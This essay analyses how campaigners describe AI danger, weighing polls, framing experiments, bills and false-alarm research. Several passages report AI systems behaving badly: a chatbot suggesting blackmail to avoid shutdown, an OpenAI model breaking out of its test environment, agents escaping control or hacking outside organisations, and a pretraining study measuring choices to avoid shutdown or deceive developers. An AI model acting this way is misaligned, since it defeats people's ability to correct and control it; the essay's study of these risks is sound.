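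The available evidence is indirect. The incident shocked people in the focus groups run by Engagious, but earlier groups already supported safety rules. The Existential Risk Observatory recorded a rise in awareness, which may be due as much to faster progress in AI as to the incident. In July, company employees had also called for tools to slow development.

National security professionals may have changed their minds too, but their views are on record only from before the loss-of-control incidents. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of those surveyed put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the work, said the incidents all came after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the answers. Repeating the survey would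 be one of the cheapest ways to find out whether these professionals' views have changed.

After the incident, voters still gave AI a low priority. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but respondents ranked it last of 13 issues they cared about. In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters wanted new regulations. Similar majorities existed before the summer, so the incident cannot have created this support.

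### Did fear of losing control collapse?

The forum post claims that a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, describe the same concern as holding steady at around 60%. If the fall were real, campaigners would have serious reason to worry, because it happened while warnings of extinction were becoming more common.

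The surveys behind the two claims do not show that this concern collapsed. Seismic ran its survey only once, in June 2025, so the results cannot show a trend without an earlier survey for comparison. Seismic Foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), does not list a fall in this concern among its main findings. It does include a figure of 60%, but for worry about AI replacing human relationships.

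The earlier survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults in each of nine countries in October 2023. In nearly all of them, more than half were worried about humans losing control of AI. Seismic's survey included Poland but left out Canada, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, so only four countries were in both. Comparing the two surveys' averages would therefore mix changes in opinion with differences between countries.

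The question format could explain the rest of the gap. In another British survey from 2023, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, 34% named humans losing control among the greatest risks of AI, far below the share who say they are worried when asked about this danger alone. If everybody worried about all ten risks on a list but could choose only three, each risk would get 30% on average. Comparing a question about a single danger with one that asks people to choose from a list would produce roughly the fall from 67% to 36%. This is a guess, since the post gives no wording for either figure.

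Futurism reports that in August 2025, 67% of more than 4,400 Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll expected AI to have consequences beyond human control. In October 2026, the same pollster found that 62% were worried about AI getting out of control. The questions differ, but the results also make a fall to 36% between the two polls seem unlikely.

The best repeated measure comes from Britain, where Deltapoll asked about the balance of AI's risks and benefits in October 2023 and again in June 2026. King's College London reports that the share seeing more risks than benefits rose from 48% to 52%. The earlier poll seems to be the government's 2023 survey, which had 1,090 British respondents, and the later one had 2,055. With those samples, the margin of error on the change is about 3.7 points, so the rise is only just detectable. The question did not ask about loss of control in particular, but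 people would probably not have become more worried about AI overall if fear of losing control had halved.

"Holding steady" is closer to the truth, though that also rests on different surveys in different countries. The safest conclusion is that most people have said they are worried whenever pollsters asked directly, and that the claimed fall to 36% should not guide strategy.

### Stories, experts and legislators

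Lawmakers may respond to frames differently from the public. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a field experiment with The Future Society, an organisation that advises on AI policy. They emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators either a story about AI, expert information or, as a control, a more neutral message. Instead of surveying the legislators, they recorded whether they engaged with the material, for example by clicking on a link.

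Stories and expert information both increased engagement, by about the same amount. This matters to anyone writing to a legislature, because many people would expect expert information to work better on a technical subject. It also supports one part of the campaigners' case, that they can use a vivid example and still get a hearing from officials.

However, a click shows only that a legislator, or more likely a staff member, was curious. The experiment did not measure whether legislators wrote bills or changed votes. The emails also did not compare a malicious machine with a careless company, so they test whether a story attracts interest but not which culprit attracts more. They went out before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had received much mail about AI. Similar emails today would have to compete with thousands of lobbyists for attention.

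Local officials in the United States were surveyed in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. In both rounds, officials expected serious harms as well as benefits, and many felt badly informed. Democrats supported regulation more strongly than Republicans did, but Republican support rose to a majority between the rounds. This shift coincided with a year of news about AI, but it can't be attributed to any particular frame because the surveys didn't include a warning message.

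Members of Congress are discussing loss of control over AI more often. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by a campaigner who meets policymakers, counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed it or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay estimates that this number doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, going from five members to 40 would take about 16 months, so either most of the growth is recent or the estimated rate is too high. The essay counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts them politically.

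The British group ControlAI offers the strongest case for warning politicians about extinction. According to the forum post, three of its staff persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The extinction frame came last in message tests on the public, but it may therefore do better in private meetings, where sceptical politicians can ask questions. However, ControlAI had no comparison group of politicians who heard about jobs or bioweapons instead, and Britain's promised AI bill has stalled despite the parliamentarians' support.

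### How the 2026 campaigns described the danger

Campaigners for stricter rules now pay people with large audiences to deliver their warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a fellowship in Berkeley that supports video makers for eight weeks if 60% of their output concerns AI's effects on society. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a popular creator to make drew 1.6 million.

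Many of these videos warn of loss of control, and the competition for clicks pushes some towards portraying AI as malevolent. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. If the new word caused the increase, its effect was large, but YouTube also promotes videos unpredictably. Views measure curiosity, which may not turn into support for any rule.

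Campaigners use a milder message with allies outside the movement. The Future of Life Institute promoted a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Labour unions, a conservative think tank, and public figures from the left and right signed it. The first heading draws on the loss-of-control frame and the second places responsibility on AI companies, but signatories need not believe that AI threatens human extinction to agree with either. The breadth of the coalition is evidence that many kinds of people find the wording acceptable, but not that it changed their minds.

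Opponents of regulation also use a moral frame. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call safety advocates "doomers", and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's bad mood about AI. In Entman's terms, the problem here is lost progress, the culprits are the people warning about AI and the remedy is light regulation. Experiments on AI warnings have almost never included this frame, although voters will hear it alongside the warnings.

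Most local campaigning is driven by other concerns. More than 800 community groups in 49 states oppose data centres, usually over water, electricity bills and noise, according to the forum post. The post compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, which drew about 300 people, with a petition that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre in one Pennsylvania town. These figures are hard to compare, because signing takes a minute and a march takes a day, and the 2023 open letter for a pause collected tens of thousands of signatures. Still, the townspeople had an identifiable company to blame and a planning board that could say no, and both make a remedy believable, as Witte's theory of fear requires.

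### Elections and bills

No election so far has isolated the effect of a message about AI, because every election involves many other issues. The best-known test was the campaign of Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety rules who ran for Congress in New York in 2026, became a leading target of the AI industry's political spending, and lost. He may have lost because voters disliked his message, because the spending worked, or because voters preferred a rival for reasons unrelated to AI.

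A campaign could learn much more by dividing a state's voting districts into random groups, sending each group a leaflet that blames a different culprit, and comparing turnout and results. Political campaigns already run experiments like this on other subjects. AI is near the bottom of voters' priorities, so the effects would probably be small, and the campaign would need hundreds of districts to detect them.

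Bills offer slightly better evidence that incidents matter, though not that they work through public opinion. The strongest federal proposals all appeared after the summer of 2026. Sanders and Schiff both cited agents that escape their makers' control when they called for new rules. The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act, which covers unintended actions against third parties, fits what happened to Hugging Face. The sponsors may already have had the provision in mind, but the match suggests that lawmakers choose the remedy that best fits the latest harm.

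None of these proposals has become law, which is not surprising given how little majorities usually achieve alone. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 policy questions and found in 2014 that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the American government did. The forum post argues that this finding describes issues that get little public attention, on which lobbying works best, and that votes matter more once an issue becomes prominent.

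Its main example is Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old whose father spoke publicly about the harmful posts that Instagram had shown her before her death. Press coverage moved from the posts to the company that had designed the system recommending them, which resembles a move from a misuse framing to an accident framing. The case made Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 famous, but the act covers much more. It places duties on many kinds of platform, and ministers have since extended its regulator's powers to AI chatbots.

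The case shows that a law can cover more than the incident linked to it, as Seismic's strategy requires. It is weaker evidence that the incident caused the law, because the government had published its plans in 2019 and the bill was already before Parliament when a coroner ruled on Russell's death in 2022. The forum post also concedes that years of protest after American school shootings have not produced the federal gun laws that campaigners wanted, and that Covid-19, a far larger shock than any AI incident, led to little lasting reform.

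## The risks of each way of describing the danger

A frame can raise support for a rule and still do harm by leaving people with a false picture of the danger, giving one party a reason to oppose the rule, or making the next warning harder to believe. Critics have raised objections like these to all four frames. Researchers have measured only a few of these effects, sometimes by studying small language models or people who live in areas prone to tornadoes.

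### Hostile machines

In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about the group's work on AI risk featured a Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film. The film still makes it easy for sceptics to mock concerns about AI. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who complained that part of the AI safety community consists of people who "saw Terminator too many times".

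Ridicule may be less common among the public than campaigners fear. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 why they disagreed with the extinction statement, only 2.9% of them, about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction. But the statement did not mention hostile machines, and a warning that did might provoke more ridicule.

A pseudonymous forum writer, skluug, thinks campaigners should accept the comparison to the Terminator films. In the films, the military network Skynet attacks people because they try to switch it off and it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. Many researchers fear something similar, so a speaker who denies any resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity will confuse the audience. skluug also calls the denial dishonest when speakers make it to avoid sounding silly.

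*Followup on Terminator* concedes that this defence overlooked the robots. People who picture androids with guns may want to ban armed robots but see no danger in a program running in a data centre. Some answers Rethink Priorities collected suggest a related mistake. About 5% of those who disagreed said AI was not capable of causing harm, often because it has no feelings or consciousness. People who think a machine must hate humans to harm them may be reassured when told that AI doesn't hate anyone.

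Critics also say that describing AI as a villain reduces the blame placed on its makers. The experiments on human-like AI mostly provide evidence against this, though none of them used a description of a machine that wants to hurt people.

Stories about bad AI might also affect how AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying the text about AI in each version's training data. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving developers.

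| What the model read | Misaligned choices, topics the added stories covered | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of misbehaviour had a small effect, and only on the topics they covered. After the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, the model trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment is therefore a weak reason for campaigners to keep quiet about the danger, and a much better reason for developers to add stories of AI behaving well to the training data.

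### Accidents

The accident frame may lead people to treat AI's dangers as routine and expect rules to come after harm. Cars, ladders and medicines injure people every year, and the usual response is to investigate, compensate the victims and adjust the rules. Many people already prefer to wait on AI. Among those who rejected the extinction statement, 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet.

Waiting to act on a danger makes sense if the first failure is small enough to learn from. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the rubber seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather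 forecast, they recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. Its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

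*Challenger* also shows how to defend the accident frame. Nobody wanted the crew to die, yet the story has culprits, an ignored warning and an obvious remedy, which is to stop managers from overruling a safety team. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people likewise blamed a developer that had skipped its tests or ignored their results. The frame can also support rules that apply before harm occurs. Airliners and new drugs need approval before anyone uses them, and most voters preferred a formal review of AI models when the AI Policy Institute compared them with drugs.

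Whether the accident frame makes people complacent probably depends on which accident they have in mind. A chatbot that gives bad advice brings to mind refunds and lawsuits, while a reactor accident brings to mind inspectors. Researchers could test this by describing the same AI failure with each comparison and asking people whether the rules should come before or after the harm. Until they do, the claim about complacency remains untested.

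### Misuse

Describing the danger as bad people with a powerful tool makes it natural to keep the tool and knowledge about it away from them. If a report shows that a particular model can help make a virus, attackers learn which model to use. Developers and governments therefore have a good reason to hide test results, but they can also use it as an excuse to hide embarrassing ones.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the caution had been warranted, because few had been able to examine the full model before its release.

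A developer can usually publish the result of a dangerous test without publishing the method, and can give the full details to independent reviewers. That would partly provide the published safety results that most Americans want.

Surveillance is harder to limit. A company can spot someone planning a poisoning only by monitoring what its users type. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility that, if technology ever let a small group destroy civilisation, preventing it might require watching everyone all the time. Supporters of monitoring can point out that banks already watch for money laundering without recording every conversation, and that companies could watch for only a few dangerous subjects.

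Describing the danger as misuse also strengthens the case against openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anybody can run a copy and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. But outside researchers use open models to look for faults, and small firms use them to avoid depending on large ones. A fair rule would restrict only models that add a lot to what a determined criminal can already find. None of the experiments on warnings or blame measured how much privacy or openness people would give up.

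A warning about Chinese AI can become an argument for building American AI faster, and that argument appeals more to Republicans than to Democrats. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said that being the leader in AI was important.

Support for caution shrinks when a question mentions that slowing down could mean losing the lead in AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

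The polls asked different questions nine months apart, so the gap between their results does not show a framing effect. The race argument also does not always persuade most voters, since a majority in Change Research's April poll still chose stricter rules. Campaigners who want to warn about misuse without inviting this argument could describe a criminal or a terrorist group rather than a foreign government.

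### Loss of control

Hardly anybody can check a claim that humans might lose control of AI, so disbelief is the obvious risk. The best evidence on why people disbelieve it comes from a 2023 Rethink Priorities study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement on extinction risk, and why. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and one comment could count under several.

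| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer than a quarter of the objectors, about 80 people or 7% of everyone surveyed, said that AI would not cause extinction. Others probably doubted it without saying so. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13% put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, although the median estimate was 15%.

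The most common objection was that nuclear war, pandemics or climate change deserved more attention than AI. Younger objectors gave this reason more often (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). Someone who rejects the comparison with nuclear war might still support testing AI models, so the problem is more with the sentence's wording than with the frame. A campaigner could avoid it by dropping the comparison.

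Many respondents seemed to think that nobody needed to act today if today's AI could not cause extinction. One objector recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later everyone was still here. The researchers suggest answering the objection that AI is not a threat yet by explaining that preparations take a long time.

The study is limited because its sample was not representative and people's stated reasons may be justifications they thought of afterwards. The statement also included no cause of extinction, so respondents supplied their own. Most importantly, people answered before the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. Fewer people may now say that AI is not a threat yet or that humans will always control it.

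People who do believe the warning may conclude that nothing can be done, as Witte's theory predicts when no remedy seems to work. Readers of Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" articles did lose confidence in safety testing. But the wider public does not seem to have given up, because more people now want politicians to act. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, and support for more regulation rose by six points to 66%.

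### Do the warnings help AI companies?

In 2023, a *Nature* editorial argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* says that companies and commentators have learned to use the public's appetite for apocalypse to gain attention. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* calls AI executives' early warnings as much a sales tactic as a sincere prediction. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* accuses the people who gave the warnings of overselling AI and thereby making its developers more powerful. His argument holds even if the warnings were sincere, since a sincere warning can also be good publicity.

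Price replies that the motives of some speakers can't settle whether the danger is real. Leading academic scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, have given the same warning. Price points out that people who resent a safety team's advice often attack the team's character, and good institutions try to ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Marcus's argument also depends on the technology falling short of what its makers promised, which is harder to maintain after a year in which AI agents hacked into outside organisations.

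The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether their warnings serve as advertising. Some executives have warned of extinction, yet political committees backed by Meta and OpenAI spend money attacking "doomers", which would be odd if the warnings were simply good advertising. Searches found no experiment on whether a warning makes people more willing to buy or invest in AI, though this would be easy to test. The nearest evidence is Hoes and Gilardi's study, in which headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe.

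The frame might also favour large firms through the rules it supports. For example, a licence that cost $5 million a year in tests and paperwork would take 0.05% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion, and 25% at one earning $20 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers and less capable models, as California's SB 53 does by concentrating on large developers. The exemption would not help a small company that wants to compete at the frontier, so existing firms would keep some advantage, and supporters of licensing have to argue that the extra safety justifies it.

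Gizmodo makes the more serious charge that years of dangerous rhetoric are now leading to violence. Accusing named executives of knowingly risking everyone's lives could give an unstable person a target. We can't conclude from one attacker's reading habits that a warning caused an attack, and a rule against alarming language would also suppress true warnings. Campaigners can still reduce the risk by directing anger at a decision that a legislature can change and by plainly condemning violence.

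### Will AI go the way of climate change?

American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation* (2025) describes two explanations for the deep divide among American politicians over climate change, both set out in an article co-authored by the sociologist Dana Fisher. On the "intrinsic" view, beliefs about climate are a core part of political identity, and the two sides have become more extreme over time. On the "instrumental" view, politicians use the issue strategically and sharpen the disagreement when a major event puts climate in the news, so the disagreement rises and falls.

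The main risk for AI campaigners depends on which explanation applies. If the intrinsic view applies, they should worry most about any frame that makes concern about AI a sign of party loyalty, because the damage would be hard to undo. If the instrumental view applies, the risk is greatest after an incident, when campaigners are also most likely to get attention. Navigator's figures show that attention to AI is growing quickly, which campaigners want but politicians also need before a fight over AI is worth having.

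Democrats and Republicans don't yet disagree much about the basic goal. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a September survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans gave safety priority over innovation. But 4% of Democrats approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, compared with 40% of Republicans. Voters who agree about the danger can still split by party when a question mentions a politician, so a frame that blames the president or his critics would probably split them too.

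Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. Politicians have been less united than voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican and Democratic officials also disagreed on specific measures, such as bias audits for hiring software and taxes on robots.

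In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how American states passed AI laws with bipartisan support between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 state legislators and examined laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who campaigns for them, and which existing policy area the issue joins.

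In Colorado, limits on facial recognition won support from both parties when advocates presented the technology as an issue for schools as well as the police. In Idaho, advocates wanted transparency about software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They presented the issue as a general question about AI instead of a fight over criminal justice. Academic witnesses helped, because legislators from both parties were willing to listen to them.

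The accident frame might keep its broad appeal if advocates use a faulty product as their example, but lose some of it if they use biased policing. The misuse frame could tie AI to national security, where Republicans worry more about leadership. Loss of control doesn't clearly belong to either party's older disputes, which may help explain why unions and a conservative think tank signed the same declaration about keeping humans in charge.

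Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they missed bills that failed because of partisanship. They also warn that early agreement often concerned mild measures such as transparency. People who distrust government would have to accept much more under licences or pauses, so agreement on the danger may not last once they see a detailed proposal.

### When the predicted disaster does not come

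Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now* (2021) examined 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970 (Labroots, 2021). Rode points out that people can only see the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast if it fails, since nobody would survive to see it come true. He argues that a string of failures can undermine trust in the underlying science. Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty were less visible online. Scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other people, so careful forecasts may reach fewer readers.

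Their argument that failure reduces trust is plausible, and researchers have tested it on weather warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to the record of warnings in their counties. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to take shelter. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their guesses about false alarms were unrelated to the local record.

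Other evidence is less reassuring. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier study that found tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for the strength of the storms. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes a controlled experiment in which participants received advice on when to salt against ice. They trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect of the extra false alarms was moderate, and giving the probability of freezing made warnings more effective.

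People in tornado-prone areas know that some warnings come true, because they see the damage. Nobody can learn this from an extinction, so the public may be less patient with false alarms about AI than with false alarms about tornadoes.

How much a decade without an AI disaster should reduce trust in a warning depends on what the warning said. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance of a disaster within ten years, another thinks the chance is much higher, and you initially think each is equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a disaster, the first expert's estimate becomes more likely to be right than the second's.

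| The alarmed expert's forecast | Chance that the alarmed expert was right, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |

If a decade passes without a catastrophe, an expert who put the chance at 10% loses almost no credibility, because that forecast also made a quiet decade the likely outcome, while an expert who said 90% should lose nearly all credibility on the subject. A campaigner who turns "a one in ten chance" into "this will kill us" therefore takes a large risk with the trust that later warnings will depend on.

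*How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that people should be more tolerant of false alarms. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a wasted warning, up to 99 false alarms are worth raising to prevent one attack. The essay proposes keeping detailed records of predictions and scoring them instead of mocking anyone whose warning fails. A reader replied that the shepherd and the neighbours may have different stakes. If an attack is only ten times as bad for the neighbours as a wasted trip, they will stop coming after far fewer false alarms than the shepherd would accept. This objection also applies well to AI, because a researcher who thinks about extinction all day accepts more false alarms than a voter worried about rent.

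A warning that prevents harm can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing software that would have misread the year 2000, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. AI campaigners should expect the same reaction if safety rules work. They could prepare by saying in advance what they expect to happen without the rules, by when, and what would change their minds.

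Admitting a mistake seems wiser than hiding it. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that the public saw researchers as more credible when they criticised their own work and said they would reform. But it also reviews earlier experiments in which announcing reforms made no difference to trust or lowered it. Campaigners may also not get the benefit of the doubt that scientists do.

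### Leading with a danger that is not the main concern

Seismic campaigns on jobs and children in the hope of building institutions that will also prevent a catastrophe. Accurate messages are not enough to make this strategy honest, because a parent who signs a petition after hearing about a teenager's death may be supporting a cause she has never heard of.

Choosing what to stress is not deceptive in itself. A doctor worried about cancer can honestly tell a smoker how much money quitting would save, because the saving is real, quitting brings it about, and the patient knows about the cancer. A campaigner could meet the same standard by describing a real harm without exaggerating how often it happens, asking for a rule that would reduce it, and being open about the rule's other purposes.

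The second condition is the easiest to break. A law that requires tests for help with bioweapons would do nothing for a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot. A campaign that used the teenager to pass that law would mislead the parent, even if every sentence in its leaflet was true. Pre-release tests that covered both dangers would give her what she signed for. The same standard applies to an AI company that warns about China when its main worry is the cost of regulation.

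skluug's principle, that a speaker should care first whether a message is true and only then about its effect, supports openness about motives. So does prudence. Opponents already accuse safety advocates of having a hidden agenda, and a campaign that conceals its main concern gives them something to expose. Against this, a campaigner might say that mentioning extinction would drive away people who would gladly support the same rule for other reasons, and that allies in politics rarely share all their motives.

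An experiment could show how much hiding the motive affects support. Researchers would give everyone the same message about children and the same proposed rule, but tell a random half that the group behind it is mainly worried about extinction. If support held up in that half, campaigners would have no reason to hide their motive. If it fell sharply, they would know that some supporters had backed the rule only because nobody told them.
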